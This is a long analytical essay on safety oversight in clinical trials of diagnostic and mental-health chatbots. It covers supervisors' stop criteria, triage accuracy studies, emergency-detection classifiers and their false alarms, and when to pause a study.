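The Chinese trial of the PreA chatbot offers some reassurance about anchoring. Its report, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, describes trying to tell from the doctors' notes alone whether a patient had used PreA. The classification did little better than chance (P = 0.81), and a comparison of history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment found no significant differences either. These results make it unlikely that doctors copied the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. They are weaker evidence against doctors occasionally following a wrong suggestion, because a handful of such cases would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

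The appointment also works as a check only if the patient turns up. A patient wrongly reassured by the chatbot might cancel, and then nobody would notice the error.

The supervisor's corrections may not have reached the doctor. Brodeur and colleagues mention only that doctors received the transcript and the automatic summary, and the supervisor debriefed the patient by voice after the chat had ended. A doctor could therefore have read a mistake without knowing that the supervisor had already corrected it with the patient. A one-line note from the supervisor at the top of the transcript would have prevented that.

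## When the supervisor must stop a conversation

A safety supervisor who notices a problem can end the chat, speak up and let it continue, or save the correction for the debrief. The Boston team gave its supervisors four criteria for ending a chat. According to Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, the supervisors were trained to trigger a safety stop whenever a chat met any of them.

| Short name | Published wording | What the supervisor has to judge |
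|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Immediate concern for harm to self or others" | Whether the danger is immediate |
| Distress | "Significant emotional distress exhibited by the patient related to the AI interaction" | How severe the distress is and what caused it |
| Clinical harm | "Potential for clinical harm identified by the supervisor based on the conversation" | How likely and how serious the harm is |
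| Request | "Explicit request from the patient to end the session" | Very little |

### What each criterion covers

The danger criterion applies to a patient who writes that they plan to kill themselves or hurt someone. Clinicians usually use "harm to self or others" in this psychiatric sense, so a heart attack during the chat fits better under clinical harm, although the wording allows either reading. Vague remarks are harder to judge, because a patient who writes that their family would be better off without them may be in immediate danger or may be tired of being ill.

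The wording leaves out harm that someone else is doing to the patient. A person who booked a visit for bruised ribs might tell a chatbot about a violent partner. Some mental-health chatbot studies cover this. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of a therapy chatbot for students, the software flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate human follow-up. "Any mention" is a low threshold, but two people are unlikely to apply it differently.

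The distress criterion has three conditions: the distress must be significant, the patient must show it, and it must relate to the conversation with the AI. A supervisor following typed text has little evidence for any of them, since a badly frightened patient may just give shorter answers. A patient already distraught about a lump when the chat begins would not meet the criterion, even if continuing made no sense, because AMIE didn't cause the distress. The criterion also misses distress that starts after the call, while the patient waits for the appointment.

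*Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of a group-adapted Somatic Experiencing®*, which covers group therapy for survivors of sexual assault, has similar wording but a different qualifier. A participant may leave the intervention if the facilitator sees significant distress that requires individual therapy. The facilitator has to judge what the person needs, which is probably easier than working out what upset them.

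The clinical-harm criterion covers most of the medical dangers, including false reassurance, dangerous advice about a drug and missed red-flag symptoms, which usually fall under no other criterion. The Boston team published no threshold for how likely or how serious the harm has to be. Taken literally, "potential" harm would include almost any lapse, because even a skipped question about allergies could injure someone. The supervisors evidently read it more narrowly, since the panel later found gaps in some of AMIE's histories and nobody had stopped those chats.

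A supervisor also has to decide whether to take their own corrections into account. If the agent tells a patient to double the dose of a heart drug, the advice is dangerous, but the supervisor can correct it before the patient acts on it. One supervisor might judge the message alone and stop the chat, while another might consider the likely outcome, let the chat finish and correct the advice in the debrief. Both readings fit the published wording. Under the more lenient one, supervisors would hardly ever need to stop a chat, because their presence removes most of the potential for harm.

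*A study protocol for a randomized controlled feasibility trial of behavioural therapy*, which covers people with bipolar disorder, sets a higher and clearer threshold. Participants leave if they or the research team believe that continuing is likely to cause a serious adverse reaction, meaning one that leads to significant impairment, hospitalisation or death. This would be the wrong rule for a diagnostic chatbot. If 1 in 20 patients given a certain reassurance were having a heart attack, serious harm would not be "likely" for any one of them, but no careful doctor would let the message stand. Boston's "potential" handles rare but grave harms better, but is vague about minor ones.

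The request criterion needs the least judgement, but it is a strange measure of safety because it includes a patient who explicitly asks to stop when a visitor arrives and misses one who closes the browser in annoyance. AMIE's wrap-up phase is also open-ended, so the patient decides when a normal chat ends. The criterion presumably means a request to end early, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

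### Four constructed conversations

The four conversations below are invented. A stop is "required" if the conversation clearly meets a criterion, and "allowed" if a careful supervisor could decide either way.

A patient with a sore throat mentions that she had her appendix out in 2005, and the agent's summary gives the year as 2015. No criterion covers this mistake. The supervisor can correct it in the debrief, and two supervisors would disagree at most about whether to mention it. But if a patient with a swollen calf had an operation three weeks ago and the agent recorded it as ten years ago, the error would hide a strong reason to suspect a blood clot. A rule that classed all wrong dates as minor would therefore fail for this patient.

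A 58-year-old man has booked a visit for heartburn. He writes that since Monday he has felt tightness in his chest whenever he climbs the stairs. The agent replies that this is probably a strained muscle and can wait for his appointment in four days. Under the clinical-harm criterion, the supervisor must stop the conversation, because new chest tightness on exertion can precede a heart attack and the agent has given him a reason not to seek help.

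Supervisors could still differ on what to do and when. One might unmute immediately and end the chat. Another might wait for the next message in case the agent asks about the stairs and corrects itself. Waiting is hard to defend if the man has pain now, but easier to defend if he feels fine. A supervisor might also break in, arrange for him to be seen that day, and then let him finish the chat so that the doctor gets a full history. This could protect him as well as ending the chat would, but a study that counts only ended chats would record no safety stop.

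A 62-year-old woman reports weight loss and blood in her stool. The agent tentatively includes bowel cancer in its list of possible causes, as a good doctor might. She writes that her mother died of it and that she can't stop shaking. One supervisor would call this distress related to the AI, because she read about cancer in the chat. Another would attribute it to the possible cancer, which a human doctor would also have had to raise. The criteria allow the supervisor to stop the conversation but don't clearly require it.

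It is also unclear whether stopping the chat would help her. She has already read the list, and an abrupt ending might seem to confirm her fears. She needs a physician to talk to her, whether or not the chat continues afterwards. The protocol *One-Session Versus Three-Sessions of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Public Speaking Anxiety* has a rule for a similar situation. It does not treat anxiety as a reason to stop, since the exercises are meant to cause some. The therapist suspends them only if the participant is significantly distressed and, after talking it over, still doesn't want to continue. The situations differ because a diagnostic chat isn't meant to cause anxiety, but talking with her before deciding whether to stop would suit this case well.

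Keeping alarming messages off the screen could also hide information that patients need. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, a study of chatbot answers about a rare autoimmune disease, clinicians read each answer before the patient did. They would have replaced any that was unsafe or "anxiety-provoking", but found none. If researchers applied the same rule to a diagnostic agent, a clinician might remove a correct warning about cancer because it was frightening.

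In the last case, a man who booked for dizziness answers three questions and then types nothing for four minutes. He hasn't asked to stop or shown distress, and the agent has written nothing dangerous, so the criteria don't cover him. A Boston supervisor could unmute and ask if he is all right. The patient would usually be typing slowly or answering the door, but a dizzy patient who falls silent may have fainted. Supervisors could easily disagree about how long to wait, especially with older patients, who often took a long time to type.

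Silence from a user is a much bigger problem when nobody is watching the conversation. *Utilization of Self-Diagnosis Health Chatbots in Real-World Settings* examined 47,684 consultations with DoctorBot, a self-diagnosis chatbot, and found that users had abandoned 35.6% of them. More than half of these users left within the first five rounds of conversation. Most had probably lost interest, but an abandoned chat looks the same if the user has collapsed. Under the bipolar-therapy protocol, a person who misses more than three sessions in a row without explanation counts as having left therapy, and the therapist tries to contact them in the meantime. A chatbot trial could likewise limit unexplained silence and require staff to check on the user, but they would need to act within minutes.

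### How the definition changes the count

Four kinds of event could disturb a Boston chat: a safety stop, a supervisor remark, a technical failure, and the discovery that a patient met an exclusion criterion. The study's headline figure of zero covers only safety stops. Live Well News reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats in the Lancet version of the study, while the preprint reported three. The table shows how the total grows as more of these events are counted. It uses the higher figure and assumes that no chat falls into two categories.

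| Events included | Chats affected, of 114 started |
|---|---|
| Safety stops only | 0 |
| Also exclusions discovered during the chat | 2 (1.8%) |
| Also supervisor remarks | up to 8 (7.0%) |
| Also system failures | up to 13 (11.4%) |
| Also protocol deviations and patients' technical problems | up to 20 (17.5%) |

Calling 17.5% AMIE's rate of unsafe chats would be unfair, because that figure includes technical problems, such as a broken microphone, that are unrelated to the quality of its medical advice. But zero is too narrow a count of how often patients needed a human for something other than technical help. The figure of up to eight is closer, although it counts adding a minor detail the same as making a serious correction.

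The categories can also overlap. If the patient excluded over a mental-health concern had also written about suicide, the supervisor could have recorded either a safety stop for danger or an exclusion, and the published criteria don't establish which label takes priority. Automatic endings also make conversations harder to classify. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* used simulated patients, and its software cut off every conversation at 30 messages. With a real patient, that limit could end the chat just before the patient mentioned chest pain, and a study could still record the chat as complete.

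The registry entry is unclear about whether a chat must end to be counted. In the copy on MedPath, the investigators named the outcome "Chat terminations" but defined it as the number of interruptions over safety concerns. A supervisor who breaks in about chest pain and then lets the patient continue has interrupted the chat without terminating it. When in doubt, supervisors also had a reason to make a remark rather than stop the chat, because a remark deals with the problem and keeps the patient in the study, while a stop leaves the study with one fewer completed conversation. Nothing suggests that they held back for this reason, but a definition that didn't depend on the chat ending would remove that incentive.

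A pilot of a mental wellness chatbot shows how it can help to report both automatic alerts and what clinicians decided about them. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) followed 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression for two weeks. Several of the researchers worked for the chatbot's developer, Spring Health. The team set an automatic classifier to be highly sensitive to signs of harm to the user, to others, or from others. The classifier raised alerts for ten participants, or 8%. Clinicians reviewed each alert within two hours and decided that none met the threshold for a safety call.

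Five of the ten alerts concerned self-harm, two harm to others and three harm from others. The self-harm alerts came from remarks such as a fear of dying during a panic attack or a feeling of being a burden, and none involved suicidal thoughts. The study could therefore have reported either ten safety events or none. Graupensperger and colleagues gave both figures, so readers can see how much the zero depends on the threshold used. The Boston surveys give no comparable count of the times a supervisor considered stopping a conversation but decided against it.

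### Broad criteria or explicit ones

The Boston researchers deliberately wrote broad criteria to cover a wide range of safety concerns, including ones they had not foreseen. This is reasonable because nobody can list in advance everything a language model might write, and a physician who sees a patient in danger shouldn't have to check whether the danger is on a list. If supervisors use broad criteria freely, a count of zero stops is also more reassuring than it would be under a short list of specific errors.

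Without a threshold, though, the number of stops in one study is hard to compare with the number in another. If a second hospital reported six stops in 100 chats, its chatbot might be more dangerous than AMIE, or its doctors might be quicker to step in. Explicit criteria would make these two explanations easier to tell apart, and would let researchers test whether two supervisors watching the same chat agree on when to stop it.

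Percentage agreement between supervisors is misleading here because stops are rare. Suppose two supervisors independently watch the same 100 chats and each stops five, with only one stopped chat in common. Both let 91 chats run, so they agree on 92 of the 100. If each had picked five chats at random, they would still be expected to agree on 90.5% (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

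The Boston data can't provide such a figure, because the study did not have a second supervisor judge the same chats for safety stops. Even if it had, kappa is undefined when neither supervisor stops anything. Researchers would need chats that contain real problems, such as the altered transcripts proposed earlier for testing detection. The test should distinguish between supervisors who miss an error and those who notice it but judge it harmless, because clearer criteria help only the second group.

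A trial can also combine specific triggers with a general clause. *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy*, the protocol for a guided self-help program in Japan, leaves the decision to stop to the trial therapist. It gives examples of when to stop, including serious and imminent thoughts of suicide, but the therapist may also stop for other reasons. A chatbot study could do the same and report stops under the general clause separately. If supervisors kept using that clause for the same problem, the researchers would know to add that problem to the list.

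### What a fuller rule would specify

A supervisor needs to know when to act and what to do. Boston's safety plans may have included more instructions than the published criteria, but other hospitals can't follow unpublished instructions. A complete rule would state the trigger, the action, a time limit, whom to inform, and whether the chat may resume.

A supervisor can also intervene without stopping the conversation. *Effectiveness of peer counselling in addressing psychological distress and exposure to violence*, a trial protocol from Nepal, allows counsellors to shorten, pause or slow down a session when a participant is overwhelmed or tired. If the participant intends suicide or faces a rising risk of violence, counsellors postpone the session and refer the participant to specialist care at once. This range of responses would have suited the woman frightened by the mention of cancer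 much better than a choice between stopping the chat and leaving it alone.

Time limits depend on how closely someone is watching. A live supervisor can react in seconds. Spring Health's clinicians had two hours, which would be too long for a chatbot that may be giving false reassurance about chest pain. Fujita, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth*, planned weekly checks by research assistants who were not physicians. They recruited adolescents waiting for psychiatric care and screened out those who needed urgent help. All three who consented later withdrew or became ineligible, so the trial produced no evidence on whether weekly checks were enough.

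The rule should also cover what happens to the data from a stopped chat. The Boston study would have treated such a chat as incomplete and left it out of the results on diagnosis and patient experience. This made no difference because no chats were stopped, but in a larger trial it would remove some of the worst conversations and make the agent look better than it was. *Implementation of a digital nurse*, a protocol for a trial that helps older people with depression use health apps, handles this well. The researchers record when and why a participant stops the intervention, and continue with the remaining assessments unless the participant also leaves the study.

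The following draft applies these points to a live-supervised chat. Its time limits are illustrative, and a trial would need to test them.

| Trigger | Action | Time limit | Whom to inform | May the chat resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient describes suicidal intent, a threat to others or violence from someone else | End the chat and take over by voice | Immediately | Emergency or crisis services if needed, and the patient's doctor | No |
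| Agent wrongly reassures the patient about a red-flag symptom | Interrupt, correct the message and assess urgency | 15 seconds after the message | The patient's doctor, the same day | Only once the physician has ruled out an emergency |
| Patient is clearly distressed, whatever the cause | Pause and talk to the patient | One minute | The patient's doctor, if the distress continues | If the patient wants to |
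| Patient stops replying without explanation | Unmute and ask, then phone | Two minutes, or sooner after a worrying symptom | Emergency services if the patient may have collapsed | Once the patient is found to be well |
| Patient asks to end early | End the chat and ask whether something was wrong | Immediately | The study team, with the reason if given | If the patient changes their mind |
| Agent gets a detail wrong that doesn't affect care | Correct it in the debrief | Before the call ends | The patient's doctor, in a note on the transcript | No pause needed |
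| Supervisor sees any other danger | Interrupt and explain the concern | Immediately | The study team and the patient's doctor | At the supervisor's discretion |

Under this rule, researchers would count every safety interruption, whether or not the chat continued, and would report separately how many interruptions ended the chat. The results would then include the man with chest tightness even if his supervisor had let him finish the chat.

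## What happens when a patient reports urgent symptoms

Many red-flag symptoms are ordinary complaints accompanied by one detail that suggests danger. Dizziness after a skipped meal usually passes, but dizziness with weakness on one side of the body may be a stroke. Chest tightness is common in people with asthma, but it is alarming when it keeps returning soon after they use their inhaler. Vomiting is usually harmless, but in someone with type 1 diabetes who has missed their insulin, it can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without prompt treatment.

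A patient who types "I feel dizzy" has not yet reported a red flag, so a diagnostic agent has to ask about weakness and then recognise that a "yes" changes how soon the patient needs care. Its advice helps only if the patient gets to a hospital. An agent can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so its performance on one is weak evidence of how it will perform on the others.

### The escalation chain

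Escalation means passing a patient to a clinician or to emergency care because of what the conversation reveals. The table follows a hypothetical patient with dizziness through a chat that a clinician supervises in real time.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | It asks about weakness, speech and walking | It settles on dehydration and never asks |
| Agent recognises | It treats new weakness in one arm as a possible stroke | It adds stroke to its list but doesn't change the urgency |
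| Agent advises | It tells the patient to call an ambulance now | It says "today", or buries the instruction among self-care tips |
| Supervisor takes over | The physician confirms the symptoms by voice and makes sure someone calls | The physician notices late, or loses time on questions that wouldn't change the decision |
| Patient goes to care | An ambulance takes the patient to hospital | The patient refuses, worries about the cost, or has given an old address |
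| Someone checks | A member of staff phones that day to confirm that the patient arrived | Everyone assumes that a colleague has phoned |

A live supervisor can make up for a failure in the first three steps by asking the missing question or giving the right advice. On a video call, they can also ask the patient to smile and raise both arms, a quick check for stroke that a text-only agent can't do. But a normal result doesn't rule out a stroke, so the check shouldn't delay the ambulance.

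Without the supervisor and the follow-up call, a patient with an emergency reaches care only if all four remaining steps work. If each step worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, about 19% of these patients would not reach care (1 − 0.95⁴).

Staff in a remote study also have to know where the patient is. A supervisor in Boston who dials 911 normally reaches a local dispatcher, who needs an address to send help elsewhere. The address in the medical record may be wrong if the patient is chatting from work or a relative's house. In the small Boston study, one participant turned out to be in another state for her video visit. Staff can ask for the patient's current address and phone number before the chat starts, and ask again if the patient moves. Brodeur and colleagues don't mention such a check, although their safety plans may have included one.

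The last step needs a deadline. Checking the chart later was enough for the two Boston patients who missed their appointments, but it would be far too slow for someone with a suspected stroke who lies down instead of calling an ambulance.

Nobody in the Boston study was sent to emergency care, and the supervisors' two remarks about urgent care didn't lead to a referral, so no participant went through the whole process. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE has been trained to recommend an emergency room visit when necessary, but accept that its ability to do this safely with real patients "remains unstudied". Most evidence so far on how language models handle emergencies comes from written cases and simulated conversations.

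### ChatGPT Health and the re-test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published its first independent safety evaluation in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' own institution, describes the design. The team wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each, drawing on guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or insurance, or whether someone played down the symptoms, which produced 960 replies.

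ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of the emergencies and overtriaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. In one asthma case, however, it advised waiting even though its own explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure.

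The 52% figure is based on only four of the 60 cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that these were the only cases in which the emergency room was the sole acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis. Each case was run in 16 versions, giving 64 replies, of which 33 were not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health's replies fell short in 28 of the 32 asthma versions (88%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis versions (16%), so the pooled figure describes neither condition well.

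In the original test, the chatbot also had to pick one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions. To see how much these restrictions mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 cases through six newer general-purpose models in several formats. The models undertriaged the four emergency cases 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% with a patient-style message and a free-form answer, and 21% with the same message and a one-letter answer.

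The 50% figure overstates how alarming the free-text answers were. Every answer counted as undertriage fell into the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although the advice was to be seen the same day. The models typically told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids the body makes when it lacks insulin), and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't measure them. The scoring counted only the main recommendation, not these conditions.

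This re-test shows that language models in general don't have a fixed 52% rate of undertriage. It doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the team could not access from Australia. It also can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because each format produced new replies. One asthma case, described by symptoms alone, remained difficult in every format. With the original prompt, the six models sent this patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 replies. A physician on the research team doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. If clinicians disagree about the right answer, some of the measured undertriage reflects that disagreement.

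### Suicidal thoughts

OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct people at high risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line. Mount Sinai reports that in Ramaswamy's test, the alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they planned to harm themselves. A specific plan should have been among the easier signs to recognise. This pattern is worse than random failure because the people in most danger were the least likely to see the alert.

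General-purpose chatbots did better in a larger test of psychiatric emergencies, though it measured their advice on urgency, not whether a crisis alert appeared. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 written cases. The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). All 23 replies recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. The chatbots often recognized severe deterioration but justified the delay by the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence.

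Their stated confidence was high in all 23 misses, so a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a clinician would have caught none of them. However, 97% of all wrong answers were too urgent. The test also favored the chatbots because each message contained every fact needed for the decision and typically ran to more than 500 words, whereas a person in crisis may type one vague sentence.

### Asking the question and using the answer

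A test that supplies all the facts can't show whether an agent would have asked for them. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) instead gave 11 models a patient's information in stages, and at some stages the right response was to ask for more before recommending any kind of care. The models did so in 19% of replies without special instructions, and in 33.5% when a short prompt told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent appointment too early. A patient who accepts that advice may close the chat before mentioning a symptom that would have changed it.

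These percentages may understate how often the models asked questions, because a reply that began with advice and ended with a question could count as advice. But the order also matters to patients. In one example, ChatGPT answered "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" by suggesting sitting down and sipping water, then listed about a dozen reasons to call 911, followed by possible causes, before asking its questions. All of this may be sound, but a dizzy patient could easily miss the part that applies to them.

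A model may not act on a dangerous detail even when it comes up. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models simulated conversations between an emergency department nurse and a patient. The nurse asked the questions, so the models only had to judge the urgency. The researchers measured agreement with the correct urgency level using a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Given the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. On a sample of 50 conversations in which they could choose when to decide, the best model scored 0.30 and three experienced clinicians scored about 0.9.

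The models mostly settled on their ratings early, while the clinicians waited to hear more. Deleting the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the models' ratings, but deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Yet two of the models, when asked to list the red flags in those later exchanges, agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags in the most urgent simulated cases. So the models could find the warning signs and still base their ratings mainly on the first thing the patient said. This is dangerous for someone who books a visit for heartburn and mentions ten minutes later that it comes on when they climb the stairs.

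AMIE may well do better than these models, because its diagnostic validation phase and running notes both guard against deciding too early. But these features are designed to improve the list of diagnoses, and an agent can list the right condition and still be wrong about how long the patient can wait.

Written cases remain the best way to test rare emergencies, because researchers can present hundreds of them without endangering anyone and change one detail at a time. But they are often tidier than real messages. Several cases in the ChatGPT Health test gave exact durations, numbered inhaler doses and laboratory values, so the case writer had already done much of the triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance so that a model can ask questions before researchers score its advice. That would test the first three steps of the chain, but not whether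 a frightened person tells the truth, understands the advice or seeks care. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers triage of real patients the decisive test for such tools and thinks human clinicians are still better at it.

### Safety-netting

Safety-netting means telling a patient which later symptoms should make them seek urgent help. In Boston, up to five days could pass between the chat and the appointment, and a patient who was well during the chat could get worse after the supervisor had hung up.

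A useful warning names the symptom, the time and the action. For a patient with asthma, "If the tightness comes back within four hours, go to the emergency department" is more useful than "Seek help if you get worse", which leaves the patient to decide what counts as worse. Conditional advice of some kind is common in chatbots' answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched the free-text replies for phrases typical of such advice and found that about 60% made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

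An agent may also give conditional advice when it should ask a question. If it tells a dizzy patient to call an ambulance "if you have weakness on one side", it leaves the triage decision to someone who may be confused, alone or inclined to explain the weakness away. The agent should ask about symptoms that could already be present and warn about those that might develop later. Its advice should also fit the patient's circumstances. For example, advice that depends on a blood sugar reading needs an alternative for someone without a meter.

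It is less clear how well patients follow such advice. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both the care patients intended to seek and the care they got after using an AI symptom checker. Patients were less uncertain afterwards and used health services more appropriately. This is encouraging, but the improvement across all users could come mainly from people with minor complaints staying at home. For emergencies, a trial would need to report how many patients were told to go to hospital, how many went, and how long they took.

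### Automatic detectors and false alarms

A developer can add a separate program that reads each message and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an emergency. The program's sensitivity is the share of emergencies it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it does not flag.

Suppose that 10,000 people use an agent and 1% of them have an emergency. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of these 100 people and misses 10. With 95% specificity, it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Staff receive 585 alarms, of which about 15% are real. At five minutes per alarm, they would spend nearly 49 hours responding, more than 41 of them on false alarms.

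The rarer emergencies are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If only 1 in 1,000 people had an emergency, the same detector, used on 10,000 people, would catch 9 of the 10 emergencies and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The same detector would therefore look much less accurate at a clinic that screens its patients well, as the Boston practice did.

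Three papers report how accurately working detectors identify urgent cases. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector in a Russian service that directs patients to specialists. The researchers limited its false alarms to about 2% of non-emergencies, and at that setting it found 49% of emergencies. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) reports 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity for a detector of self-harm and harm to others, tested on synthetic conversations. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 600 real conversations from a mental-health app and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The detector flagged all six, along with five others. Most of the researchers in the last two studies worked for the companies that had developed the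 systems.

The next table applies each pair of figures to 10,000 conversations with 100 true cases.

| Detector | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| Shaposhnikov and colleagues, medical emergencies | 49 | 51 | 198 |
| Areias and colleagues, self-harm or harm to others | 92 | 8 | 1,485 |
| Stamatis and colleagues, suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 100 | 0 | 83 |

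The detectors look for different things, and researchers tested them on different material, so the table doesn't rank them. The perfect score in the last row is based on only six cases, and its 95% confidence interval for sensitivity goes down to 54%. The Russian figures are the most relevant to a diagnostic agent and the most worrying, because a detector that misses half the emergencies can't replace human monitoring.

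Most detectors produce a risk score, and developers choose the threshold at which the alarm goes off. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) states the usual view that missing an emergency is worse than being too cautious, which supports a low threshold. But false alarms can also lead to deaths if staff who have dismissed dozens in a row start to dismiss real emergencies, or if unnecessary visits crowd an emergency department.

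The same choice arises in chatbots' advice. Among the prompted models in *CARE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases and recommended urgent care in 16.5% of cases that didn't need it. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, recommended unnecessary urgent care in only 0.5% of such cases but missed 56.9% of urgent ones. Either model could look safe if a developer reported only its lower error rate.

A second check can ease the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. Areias and colleagues use a fast program to screen every message and a slower reasoning model to review the messages it flags. If a second check in the worked example confirmed 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 80% of the false ones, staff would receive about 185 alarms instead of 585. Nearly half would be real, but missed emergencies would rise from 10 to about 14. Another option is to send a conversation to a clinician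 when several models disagree about its urgency. This works only if the models make different mistakes. In the simulated triage conversations of Srirag and colleagues, the models agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, so they would often have been wrong together without triggering a review.

The timing of an alarm also matters. In 35% of the risky conversations that Areias and colleagues examined, the detector first raised an alarm at least one turn later than the psychologists who labelled them, and in 21% it was two or more turns late. They would still count these as caught. In a diagnostic chat, two turns may be enough for the agent to tell the patient that the problem can wait, so a study should report how many alarms came before the agent gave its advice.

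Detectors also depend on what patients write. One user of the app that Stamatis and colleagues studied had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, but the app's safety classifier did not flag the messages the user later wrote only in that code. A more common problem for a diagnostic agent is that a patient reports dizziness but doesn't mention a weak arm because nobody asked. No detector threshold would catch this, because the weak arm never comes up in the conversation.

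## Pausing the study and changing the model

A supervisor who ends a chat protects the patient in it. If the agent has a fault that will recur, such as never asking about blood thinners, someone also has to decide whether the next patient should start a chat. The Boston preprint describes one planned point for making that decision, after the first ten patients.

### The ten-patient pilot

Brodeur and colleagues had committed in advance to a safety pause at this point. They stopped recruiting until hospital study staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to make sure that the safety supervision was effective, so the review checked the supervisors as well as AMIE. The team then resumed recruitment without changing the protocol.

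All ten pilot patients had appointments with one of five attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors). The full study also included residents and nurse practitioners, who were booked to see 38 of the 100 patients. The pilot therefore tested only the simplest handover. After the pause, the team encountered its first visits in which the overseeing doctor had not been sent the transcript. Starting with senior doctors was sensible, but it left the other handovers untested, and a second, shorter review could have covered them.

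Ten patients are enough to reveal a common fault, but they can easily miss a rarer one. If AMIE had tended to make a particular mistake in half of its chats, the chance of seeing none in ten chats would have been about 0.1%. That chance rises to 35% (0.9^10) for a mistake that occurs in one chat in ten on average, and to about 90% for one that occurs in one in a hundred.

How strict the review was is unclear, because Brodeur and colleagues don't report how long the pause lasted or what finding would have extended it. "No changes" might mean that the reviewers found nothing wrong, or that they found small problems and judged them tolerable. A published list of findings that would require a change, such as any missed red-flag symptom, would have made this clear.

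### Who usually decides whether a study continues

Clinical researchers normally record adverse events, meaning any harm to a participant's health during the study, whether or not the treatment caused it. They report serious or unexpected ones to the ethics board. Larger and riskier trials often also have a data and safety monitoring board, made up of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the result. This board reviews the data as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial. It may rely on interim analyses, which statisticians run at planned points before the trial ends.

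The Boston preprint mentions ethics approval and the safety pause, but no monitoring board, interim analysis or adverse-event reports. Some of these may have existed but not been reported. According to the acknowledgements, Jennifer Stevens helped with the safety infrastructure, and Ken Mukamal and Ed Marcantonio helped design a safe protocol. They advised on the design, whereas a monitoring board would have reviewed the results as they came in.

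Small studies at one hospital often have no board, and few people would expect one here because the investigators registered the study as a "prospective cohort study", the usual name for research that follows people without giving them anything new. The term appears in the official title, as listed by ClinicalTrialsFind (2026), an independent directory of registry records. A full board would probably have been excessive for 100 closely watched conversations, but one physician from outside the study team could have read the pilot transcripts, with the authority to keep recruitment closed.

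The missing count of adverse events matters more, because the team already had most of what it needed to produce one. The three internists who reviewed the records to settle each diagnosis could also have counted emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths, and judged whether AMIE might have contributed to any. The count would include harm that began after the supervisor had hung up. It would not include the patient who became anxious after AMIE mentioned cancer, unless the team also asked patients or their doctors about distress.

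### What reporting guidelines require

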